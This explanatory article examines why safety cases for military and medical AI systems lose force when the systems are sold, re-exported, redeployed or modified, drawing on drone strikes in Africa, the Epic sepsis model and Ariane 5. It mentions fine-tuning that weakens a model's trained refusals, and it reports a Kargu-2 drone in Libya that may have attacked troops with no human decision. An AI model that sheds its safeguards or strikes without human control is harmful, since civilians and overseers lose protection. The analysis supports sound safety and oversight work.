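# Safety assurances that do not transfer when AI systems are resold or redeployed

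## What does a safety assurance cover, and who provides it?

A safety assurance is a claim, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe when people build, use and maintain it in stated ways. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power have worked with such claims for decades. Vendors now make them about artificial intelligence (AI) products, from chatbots to software that picks out targets for armed drones. Many of these products are later sold or put to new uses. For example, an army may sell its old aircraft, a police force may use a camera system for a new task, or a programmer may download a model and train it further. The assurance may then no longer hold, sometimes even though the product hasn't changed, because its safety depended partly on conditions outside the product.

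The qualification "in stated ways" makes a safety assurance conditional. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes assurance as confidence that rests on justified beliefs about a system and its environment. In full, the claim is that if the system has this configuration (hardware, software version, settings), works under these operating conditions, and has users who have this training and follow these rules, then the risk of harm stays below a stated level. Operating conditions are the places, inputs, tasks, users and procedures for which someone has tested the system. Engineers use a narrower term, "operational design domain", for the environment in which an AI system has shown acceptable performance. The British directive on military AI, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires a clear definition of that domain for every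 system.

When one of the conditions fails, the conditional is still true but no longer supports any conclusion. The system may still be safe in its new place, but nobody has shown that it is. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours a moratorium on military AI, argues on similar grounds that evaluations of these systems are useful only when they cover specific uses and contexts. The British ministry wants to adopt the technology quickly and disagrees with the institute about nearly everything else, so their agreement on this point carries some weight.

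Such a claim is usually set out in a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry taken from its safety standard, defines one as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The author breaks the top-level claim into smaller ones (the battery will not catch fire, the operator can always abort) and supports each with test results, calculations, service records or expert judgement. The author also lists the assumptions the argument depends on. The ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for equipment projects, includes staff numbers, training levels and the operating environment among its examples. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Its practitioners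 expect engineers to keep the document current from first design to scrapping.

It often falls short of that. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in the safety cases now used for the most capable AI models. These cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included in their safety frameworks, tend to focus on the moment of release and argue, in effect, that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of design decisions whose reasons are on record, and tests are one step among many. A later owner can check whether a recorded design reason still applies after a change, but has much less to reason from with only a test result.

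### Who stands behind the claim

The vendor is the obvious source of a safety assurance because it knows the product best, but it also profits from the sale. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how armed forces buy AI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) found that states seek assurance by testing the product themselves, hiring third parties to test it, or relying more directly on the supplier. They conclude that states need some independent way to check suppliers' claims about reliability or predictability. Engineers find it hard to apply formal proof methods to systems that learn from data, so they fall back on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture of how a system may fail. Much of the assurance therefore depends on what the contract requires the supplier to deliver and prove.

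In Britain, the contractor often writes the safety case, but the Ministry of Defence's project team owns it and independent assessors review it. The ministry requires the same level of confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops in-house, and it warns its teams that they may have to do extra assurance work where a supplier's evidence falls short. In November 2025 it launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, built with the British company Advai, to test suppliers' models against the ministry's own benchmarks. A separate legal weapon review covers whether a state can lawfully use a weapon it acquires, and draws on much the same evidence as the assessment of whether the weapon works safely.

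The safety assurance for a military AI system seldom comes from one party. The vendor vouches for the product, the buyer's testers vouch for its performance in the buyer's setting, and the commanders who will use it vouch for their own people and procedures. A second buyer inherits at most the vendor's assurance.

### Where the protection sits

The protection that an assurance describes depends on three things. One is the test evidence, which is recorded in trial reports, a log of known hazards, a list of errors and weaknesses, and a statement of the limits on safe use. These documents protect people only if the right person has them, understands them and acts on them.

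A safety assurance can also cover safety settings, which are limits inside the product. One example is a confidence threshold, which makes the software report a detection only when its own score passes a chosen figure. Other examples are a screen that blocks a weapon until a person confirms the target, and a trained refusal, which is a chatbot's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Anyone with an administrator's password can override some settings. A technical lock is a mechanism, in the product or in a service the product needs, that limits use without relying on the buyer's promise.

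The rest of the protection comes from the user organisation's rules and training. In a military, those rules include doctrine and rules of engagement. Doctrine is the military's settled view of how it fights, including how much risk to civilians it accepts. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, against whom and with whose approval its members may use force. Doctrine changes over years, while a commander can issue new rules of engagement for a single operation. Neither is part of the product, so two armies can fly the same drone with the same software and settings, but one may require a senior officer's approval for each strike while the other leaves the decision to the pilot.

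The British Ministry of Defence's safety policy for equipment, *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), distinguishes equipment that is "safe to operate" from a force that can "operate safely". It treats equipment as one of eight components of a military capability, which also include training, personnel, information and doctrine.

A sale contract mainly covers one of the eight. The buyer receives the aircraft and its software, with the settings as they are on the day, and usually manuals and perhaps a training course. The instructors who taught the first operators, the officers who approved strikes and the engineers who collected fault reports do not come with the aircraft. Test evidence could be transferred, since it is only paper or files, but vendors guard commercial secrets and armed forces classify trial results.

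Sellers do try to pass on the documents. After an inquiry into an earlier case, DE&S's *Additional guidance provided for the Disposal/Sale of articles to a 2nd Party* (2024) reminded project teams at Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement arm, that the government's sales agency needs an up-to-date safety case before any disposal or sale, and that the teams must pass on serious risks that come to light afterwards. This helps with the first carrier but does little for the third. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that foreign partners may use British-developed AI in ways that conflict with British policy. The responsible official *must* be satisfied that incoming AI meets that policy, but *should* be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the use of outgoing AI will meet it. In the ministry's drafting, "must" marks a duty and "should" a recommendation, so the weaker wording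 applies to AI that leaves the ministry's control.

### Four kinds of transfer

A new buyer brings its own staff and rules, but the seller at least knows who the buyer is and can ask questions. The seller can also demand an end-use undertaking, which is a promise about how the buyer will use the product and to whom it may pass it on. It can arrange end-use monitoring to check after delivery that the buyer is keeping that promise.

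Re-export, also called retransfer, happens when that buyer passes the system to a third party. The original vendor may have no contract with the new user and may not know about the transfer. The new user also inherits any losses or changes that occurred under the first buyer.

Redeployment means using an existing system for a new task, place or group of users. It can accompany a sale, but an owner can also do it alone, which is easy to overlook because no goods move and no one draws up a contract. The equipment itself doesn't have to change. Under Ministry of Defence policy, a difference in operator training, procedures or environment is enough to question whether the equipment is still within its safety case. The ministry's procedure for equipment projects also treats changes to safety management, such as hiring a contractor to do it, as grounds for revising the case.

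Modifying a product can be as simple as fitting a new camera or processor. For AI models it often means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. How freely outsiders can do this depends on how the developer supplies the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and change its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its output. With hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the vendor or its partner and customers only send it requests, so the vendor can keep monitoring it and can withdraw the service. A change to a model's weights or internal states that weakens its safeguards counts as tampering, even if unintended. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power were developed for systems with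 fixed boundaries and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's risks shift with fine-tuning, the tools connected to it and the setting in which it is used.

The table gives the usual pattern for each event on its own.

| Event | Test evidence | Safety settings | Users' rules and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a new buyer | Survives if the seller hands it over, but only for the tested conditions | Usually survive as delivered | Stay with the previous user |
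| Re-export | Depends on what the first buyer received and passes on | Survive as the first buyer left them | Stay with the previous user |
| Redeployment by the same owner | Stays on file, but describes the old task or place | Survive, though chosen for the old task | Largely survive, but may not suit the new task |
| Modification | Describes the earlier version | May weaken or disappear | Survive, but reflect the earlier version's behaviour |

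In practice, a buyer refits a system and then deploys it somewhere new, and less of the original safety claim holds after each step. The Ministry of Defence lists a change of use or operational context, a modification and a disposal as separate reasons to review a safety case, and a single export can easily involve all three.

### An invented example: the desert drone

This example and its figures are invented. A company builds an armed drone with target-recognition software. It tests the drone over open desert, by day, with trained operators who confirm or reject each target the software proposes. The company's assurance is roughly that, in this configuration and under these conditions, no more than two in every 1,000 proposed targets will be mistakes that the operators fail to reject. A second army then buys the drone, uses it in towns, and drops the confirmation step to save time.

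Much of the claim still holds. The wings are as strong as before, the engine runs as long on a tank of fuel, and the weapon still does not release without a command. These properties depend on the hardware and on physical conditions that differ little between the two places. The radio link is less certain, since buildings block signals. The confidence threshold has not changed, but the company chose it using desert footage, and the share of errors at a given score can change with the scene.

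The claim about mistaken targets no longer holds because the operators are gone and the software is being used over a town instead of a desert. Suppose that in the trials 20 of every 1,000 proposed targets were mistakes and the operators caught 18 of them, leaving the two stated in the assurance. Without the operators, all 20 get through, a tenfold rise even if the software performs as well over a town as it did over the desert, which it probably won't. If its errors triple among parked vans and market stalls, 60 in 1,000 get through, thirty times the figure in the assurance. The true multiple is unknown because nobody has tested the software over a town without operators. Restoring the operators would not be enough to support the claim, because their rate of catching 18 out of 20 mistakes was also measured on desert footage.

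Real regulators would question even the original desert figure. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned that AI software may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a system's overall safety case.

The confirmation step is harder for the second army to drop if the software enforces it. If the drone cannot release a weapon until someone presses a button, the army has to modify the product or persuade the company to do so, and the company may learn of the change. If the step existed only in the first army's training manual, the second army can leave it out without changing the drone, and an inspector who compared the two armies' drones part by part would find them identical.

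The second army may also have reasons for dropping the confirmation step. Its doctrine may accept more risk to civilians in exchange for speed, and its commanders may regard the step as the first army's habit and not part of what they bought, even though the company's figure of two in 1,000 depended on it.

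## Why do test results stop holding in a new setting?

Testers try one version of a product with a sample of inputs and operators, count the errors, and infer an error rate for similar cases. The hypothetical desert drone's test result did not hold over the town because both the scenery and the procedure had changed. A transfer can also change how common real targets are, or put old software into a machine its designers did not anticipate. These changes have different remedies, so a new owner needs to know which ones have happened.

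### Different inputs

A system's input distribution is the mix of cases it receives and how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is a change in that mix between testing and use. Software that learns from examples is especially vulnerable to this shift because it picks up whatever patterns separated the categories in its training data, including patterns that exist only in that data.

Major General Daniel Simpson described one such case in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program had first worked with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its own scores implied that it was right 90% of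 the time. That overconfidence is more worrying for a new owner than the low accuracy, because a confidence threshold works only if errors tend to get low scores, and here it would probably have let most errors through. Simpson gave no count of trials, and the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is unclear which caused the poor result. More data would help, but armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery and few pictures of an adversary's missiles from any other angle.

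No amount of testing in the old setting can solve this problem. Kaur (2026) explains why in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a system fails only in one kind of situation, which almost never comes up in tests but almost always comes up in use. The system will pass nearly every test and still fail nearly every time it is used. A clean result therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in a new setting unless something links the two settings. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts, which developers use to test chatbots, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts may still be close to what real attackers type.

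### Rarer targets

A detector can work exactly as well in the new place and still give much less trustworthy alerts. Testers usually report its sensitivity, the share of real targets that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other objects that it correctly leaves alone. An operator looking at an alert needs a different number, the chance that this object really is a target. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value, and it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all objects that are targets. Bayes' formula connects them:

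positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The formula divides the rate of true alerts by the rate of all alerts, true and false. For a detector with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it gives (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) = 0.190 ÷ 0.206, or about 92%, when 20% of objects are targets. When 0.5% are targets, it gives (0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) = 0.00475 ÷ 0.02465, or about 19%.

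| Out of 100,000 objects | 20% are targets | 0.5% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 20,000 | 500 |
| True alerts (95% of targets) | 19,000 | 475 |
| Other objects | 80,000 | 99,500 |
| False alerts (2% of other objects) | 1,600 | 1,990 |
| All alerts | 20,600 | 2,465 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 92% | 19% |

Between the two columns, true alerts fall fortyfold while false alerts rise only slightly. For 92% of alerts to be correct again with the rarer targets, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.04%. An army that saw the product perform on a range stocked with targets, then flew it over a district where almost every vehicle is civilian, would find that four in five alerts were wrong, even with no fault in the software.

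A different base rate is the easiest change to correct for after a transfer, because anyone who knows the new rate can redo the calculation. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, and they may not have.

### Different operators and procedures

Test results also depend on the people and rules around the system. *ARENA* (2026), a design for testing automated cyber defences, lists five things that every evaluation combines: the attack, the environment, what the environment lets the system observe, the system itself, and the rules it must obey. It defines transferability as how much of the system's competence survives a change of environment while the attack and the rules stay fixed. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the environment in a laboratory, but a sale to another army also changes the rules. A system could therefore score well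 on this measure and still be largely untested for its new owner.

The problem grows when the product is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that a human operator can act as a control because they understand the system accurately and have enough awareness, authority and time to step in. That assumption can fail if a new owner gives the job to a busier officer, who may not have enough time to do so.

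Another assumption is that test results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system. Richard and colleagues describe two hypothetical scenarios in which this assumption fails. In the first, a surveillance agent passes information about activity at sea from one watch to the next, without marking which parts it observed and which it inferred. The agent comes to act on stored material that did not exist when testers examined it, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. In the second, a national system joins a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of approval. Engineers would log this as a new connection, but it also changes who is responsible for what. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, so the scenarios show how test results could stop being valid, but not how often this happens.

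### A hospital model at new sites

Hospitals have published more careful measurements of such losses than armed forces have. Epic Systems, an American vendor of patient-record software, offers a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

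In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues published a study that tested Epic's sepsis model on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

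The change of hospital explains only part of that gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated their onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after clinicians had stepped in. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. But hospitals buy such a model to be warned before a doctor notices sepsis, so the Michigan team's test was the one that mattered to them.

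Other evidence does suggest that performance depends on the site. External checks of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

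In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version over 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the old version at every site.

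The alert threshold did not carry over nearly as well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set it at 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Local procedures also affected the results, because the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, had no usable score for this reason, and the accuracy figures exclude those patients.

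The base-rate effect appears in the same data. The model had the same sensitivity at MetroHealth in Cleveland and Oregon Health & Science University, but its specificity was higher at MetroHealth, at 96% compared with 88%. But only 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26% of Oregon's, because 1.8% of the MetroHealth patients in the analysis had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's.

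Because every site fine-tuned the model first, the study can't show how well Epic's version would have performed as shipped. It supports adapting and checking the model locally, but not relying on the vendor's figure.

### Software reused outside its design limits

Conventional software can fail in the same way. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4.

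Ariane 5's navigation software included a routine that aligned the navigation unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier rockets, this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the routine so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would share the same software. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into an integer, with an upper limit that Ariane 4 could not reach while the routine was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value passed the limit and the navigation computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had failed about a twentieth of a second earlier because it ran identical software. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct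 a deviation that had not happened.

Ariane 4's flight record was evidence that the navigation unit worked on Ariane 4's trajectory, but not on Ariane 5's. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's tests did not include it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. It also criticised the specification for not stating the limits of the chosen design. That omission matters for any resale because a new owner needs to know those limits to check whether its own conditions fall within them.

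### How much a clean test record supports

Test records are often weaker than they look even before anything changes. Suppose a system has passed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

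For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, but no stronger claim. Supporting a claim of below 0.1% takes 2,995 such trials, according to the exact count in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

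Correlated trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a system tends to pass or fail them together. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation raises the bound.

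The bound also applies only to the conditions sampled. If a drone makes 300 clean flights over desert, its failure rate over that desert is probably below 1%. Those flights alone don't rule out any failure rate over a town, even 100%.

### Foundation models in defence

Armed forces now want to use foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that using them bypasses the methods engineers have long used to assure the safety of weapons and power stations.

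Khlaaf and West start from the institute's view that evidence of safety must come from the specific use. Established practice separates verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. General benchmarks, such as puzzles or exam questions, can neither verify nor validate a system that picks out targets. Red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful answers, can't do so either unless the testers know the setting in which an answer would do harm. Khlaaf and West give the example of Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group assigned to create an evaluation framework for these models. By their account, it assessed general capabilities instead of following defence safety practice, and its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation that has published little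 about its test methods.

Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail when needed, and the second-strictest grade allows failure in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below even the 0.1% limit by testing alone would take about 3,000 independent trials in the right conditions, all without a failure. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, and all eight test language models on text. Engineers normally also rely on evidence about the design to meet such grades, but that evidence is hard to produce for a model whose inner workings its own developers can't fully explain.

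Khlaaf and West also object that AI companies are deciding how much risk the public should bear, and want democratic bodies to decide instead. A reader can reject that political claim and still accept their point about evidence. Their argument has a harder problem, which is that established methods fail too. Ariane 5 failed despite extensive reviews under a demanding engineering programme, although the programme's records were so complete that investigators found the faulty assumption within weeks.

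Defenders of foundation models argue that a model trained on many landscapes, sensors and languages should encounter fewer unfamiliar places, and that the Air Force program failed because its training was narrow. This is plausible, but high scores on existing tests are poor evidence for it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, notes that the original LIBERO tests closely resembled the models' training data, so success on them could not show that a model copes with change. Khlaaf and West add that general training widens the range of possible failures. A broad model could well make fewer errors in a new town, but those errors could be harder to foresee.

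A broad model also does little to address the other causes. If a better model cut the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example from 2% to 1%, the share of alerts that are correct when targets are rare would rise from 19% to 32%, and about two in three would still be wrong. More training data doesn't bring back an operator whom the new owner has removed. A buyer might reasonably be more optimistic about a broad model at first, but would still need to test it locally.

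### What would justify carrying a result over

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of a test are part of the claim its result supports. If so, applying the result in a new setting makes a new claim, which needs its own support. Kaur gives three requirements: there must be enough trials, the test cases must represent those in use, and success must reflect a general property of the system rather than skill at the particular test items. Moving a system to a new setting mostly threatens the second requirement, because the cases there may differ from those tested.

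The easiest check is to compare the product's written limits with the new conditions. This would have been enough to prevent the Ariane 5 failure if anyone had written the limits down. If the base rate is the only thing that has changed, a local estimate of it and Bayes' formula are enough to adjust the test results.

Testers can sometimes also correct for a change in the mix of tasks, if they know what the change is. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that recalculates, after every test, an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. Unlike ordinary bounds, this one stays valid even if testers check results as they go and choose when to stop. An extension corrects for a known difference between the mix of tasks in testing and the mix in use. Its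 use for arms exports is limited because a seller can rarely describe in advance the mix of scenes in a buyer's next war.

The remaining option is for the new owner to test the system in the new setting, on local inputs and with its own staff and procedures, before anyone acts on the output. It can then compare the alerts with what was really there and reset the thresholds. Drawing on experience with driverless cars, Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that simulation alone will miss hidden faults in weapons, and calls for physical test ranges. Trials take much more work when targets are rare. If 0.5% of objects are targets, testers would have to record and identify about 60,000 objects to observe the detector on 300 real targets.

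When a broad claim can't be supported, Richard and colleagues think a narrower one may still be possible. It would cover a bounded mission, with limits that the software enforces while it runs and a measurement of how much its behaviour varies between runs. They would also set a condition for when the evidence expires and make a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the second army's drone, such a claim might cover daytime use in one town, with an operator confirming each target, and expire when the software or the rules of engagement next change.

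## What happened when armed drones passed to armies with different rules?

Crews on the ground fly most exported armed drones by remote control, watching the video, picking the target and releasing the weapon. The drones therefore have limited autonomy and are only indirect evidence about AI. They are still useful evidence because the rules for using a drone can change completely when it passes from one army to another, even though the aircraft itself changes little.

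The Turkish drone most in demand is the Bayraktar TB2, which the company Baykar makes and the Turkish military has flown since 2014. A TB2 costs around $5 million, about a quarter of the estimated price of the leading American model, according to International Crisis Group's December 2023 commentary *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports*. African governments often buy Turkish drones to fight insurgents in remote areas.

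### Three strikes in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso has fought Islamist armed groups since 2016 and acquired its TB2s in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso* (2024) examined three TB2 strikes by the country's military between August and November 2023. The strikes killed at least 60 civilians. State-controlled media reported that all three had killed Islamist fighters and did not mention civilians.

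On 3 August, a drone bombed the weekly market at Bouro, a village controlled by JNIM, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. Survivors named 28 dead men but believed the true number was much higher. On 21 September, a strike on a funeral attended by about 100 people in the village of Bidi killed 24 men and a boy. On 18 November, three munitions hit a market near Boulkessi, just across the border in Mali, and killed at least seven men.

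Human Rights Watch interviewed 23 witnesses and seven people from non-governmental organisations. It checked their accounts against photographs, satellite images and drone footage that state television had broadcast. At Bouro, for example, the trees, roads and burn scar in the footage matched a spot about 100 metres outside the village, and a satellite image from an earlier Thursday, the market day, showed people and animals gathered there. The government did not reply to a letter setting out the findings, so its account comes only from television reports, and the crews' orders remain unknown.

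Fighters were probably at or near two of the three sites. Survivors at Bouro said four motorbikes carrying Islamist fighters entered the market at the moment of the strike, and the drone footage shows three motorbikes about 30 metres away. A trader at the market near Boulkessi saw a pickup truck carrying three armed men. State television said of the Bidi strike that the military had tracked 18 motorbikes until they stopped in a village. The footage shows at least six motorbikes on a road, then cuts to the funeral compound about 45 metres away, and it is unclear how much time passed between the two shots. Witnesses saw no fighters at the funeral.

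The TB2 carries up to four laser-guided bombs. Human Rights Watch argues that their accuracy "strongly suggests" that the markets and the funeral were the intended targets. That is a reasonable inference about where the crews aimed, but it doesn't show whether they believed the people there were fighters or knew that most were civilians and fired anyway.

Guidance can keep a bomb away from houses a few hundred metres off, but it doesn't protect people standing around the aim point. The drone's camera might have protected them, since a witness at Bouro said the aircraft flew over twice before it attacked. But seeing a crowd prevents deaths only if the crew's rules treat a crowd as a reason to hold fire.

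### A count across six countries

Drone strikes have killed civilians in several other African wars. Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* (2025) counted at least 943 civilian deaths in at least 50 incidents in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan between November 2021 and November 2024.

*Death on Delivery Sources*, by the British watchdog Drone Wars UK, lists the evidence for each incident. It draws heavily on ACLED, a non-governmental database of armed conflict, and adds press reports, human rights investigations and some social media posts. Drone Wars UK looked for events that ACLED explicitly described as drone strikes and that caused civilian casualties, and included "air strikes" only where other reporting confirmed that drones were present. The table adds up the lowest death toll given for each incident.

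| Country, as listed | Incidents | Civilian deaths (lowest figures) | Deadliest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 26 | 502 | 86 at a community gathering in Ch'obi, October 2022 |
| Burkina Faso | 7 | 100 | 30 cattle traders in Belehede, February 2022 |
| Sudan | 4 | 91 | 46 at a market in Khartoum, September 2023 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 85 | 85 at a religious festival in Tudun Biri, December 2023 |
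| Mali | 9 | 77 | 14 in the village of Douna, March 2024 |
| Mali and Burkina Faso jointly | 2 | 27 | 21 in Tinzaouatene, August 2024 |
| Somalia | 1 | 23 | 23 at a farm in Lower Shabelle, March 2024 |
| Total | 50 | 905 | |

The lowest figures add up to 905 and the highest to just over 1,000, and the toll of two incidents is unknown. The published total of 943 is within that range, so it is not quite the "absolute minimum" that Drone Wars UK calls it.

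More than half of the deaths were in Ethiopia. In January 2022, a strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in the Tigray region, killed at least 56. Human Rights Watch identified fragments there as parts of a MAM-L, a Turkish guided bomb that TB2s usually carry. Later strikes reportedly hit a primary school, an ambulance and, in November 2024, a market and health centre where at least 43 people died. After a strike on a nursery school in Tigray's capital, Mekelle, in August 2022, the Ethiopian government accused Tigrayan forces of staging civilian deaths. According to Crisis Group, the Ethiopian and Turkish governments denied press reports that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians.

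The count probably misses many deaths. Human Rights Watch's *None Can Run Away*, a 2026 investigation of killings by all sides in Burkina Faso, found that about 56% of the cases it documented did not appear in ACLED. The best-known of those cases were mostly ground attacks, so the share of drone strikes missing from ACLED may be different. The count also isn't limited to deaths from TB2s. Several of the six states also fly Chinese or Iranian drones, and nobody has verified reports that the drone over Tudun Biri was Turkish.

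The list leaves out strikes that harmed no civilians, which is a more serious limit for judging how carefully these armies used their drones. The 943 deaths could have come from 100 strikes in those three years, half of which harmed civilians, or from 5,000 strikes, of which one in a hundred did.

### Unclear control in Somalia

It can even be uncertain whose forces were using the drone. Amnesty International investigated two strikes on a farm in Somalia's Lower Shabelle region that killed 23 civilians, including 14 children, on 18 March 2024. Civilians had fled to the farm after an earlier strike on a nearby village. The second strike on the farm came about 30 minutes after the first and hit people who had come to help the survivors. Amnesty's weapons investigator identified fragments of MAM-L bombs in photographs from the site, which suggest that the drone was a TB2 but do not show who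 was operating it.

A source in the Somali government told Amnesty that officers of Somalia's intelligence agency flew TB2s in combat. The Turkish government had earlier told UN experts that it had not transferred the drones to Somalia and was operating them itself. In 2022, a Somali minister reportedly said that Turkish forces flew the drones while Somali commanders supplied the targets. Neither government answered Amnesty's letters.

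Whose rules were decisive depends on which account is correct. If Somali officers flew the drone, it had passed to a new user in practice, whatever the official position. If Turkish crews chose the target and flew the drone, no new owner's rules were involved. If the two countries divided the work, a Turkish crew may have followed Turkish rules on releasing weapons while relying on Somali rules to decide who was a target. Investigators can identify the manufacturer from scrap metal, but they would need the orders and flight records to establish which rules applied.

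### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In Libya, an exported weapon may have attacked without a human decision. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish state-owned company STM. It is a loitering munition, meaning it can wait over an area before it dives at a target and explodes.

According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, in 2020. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops and their supply convoys, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. It also held Türkiye responsible for transferring the Kargu-2 to the Tripoli side in breach of a UN arms embargo.

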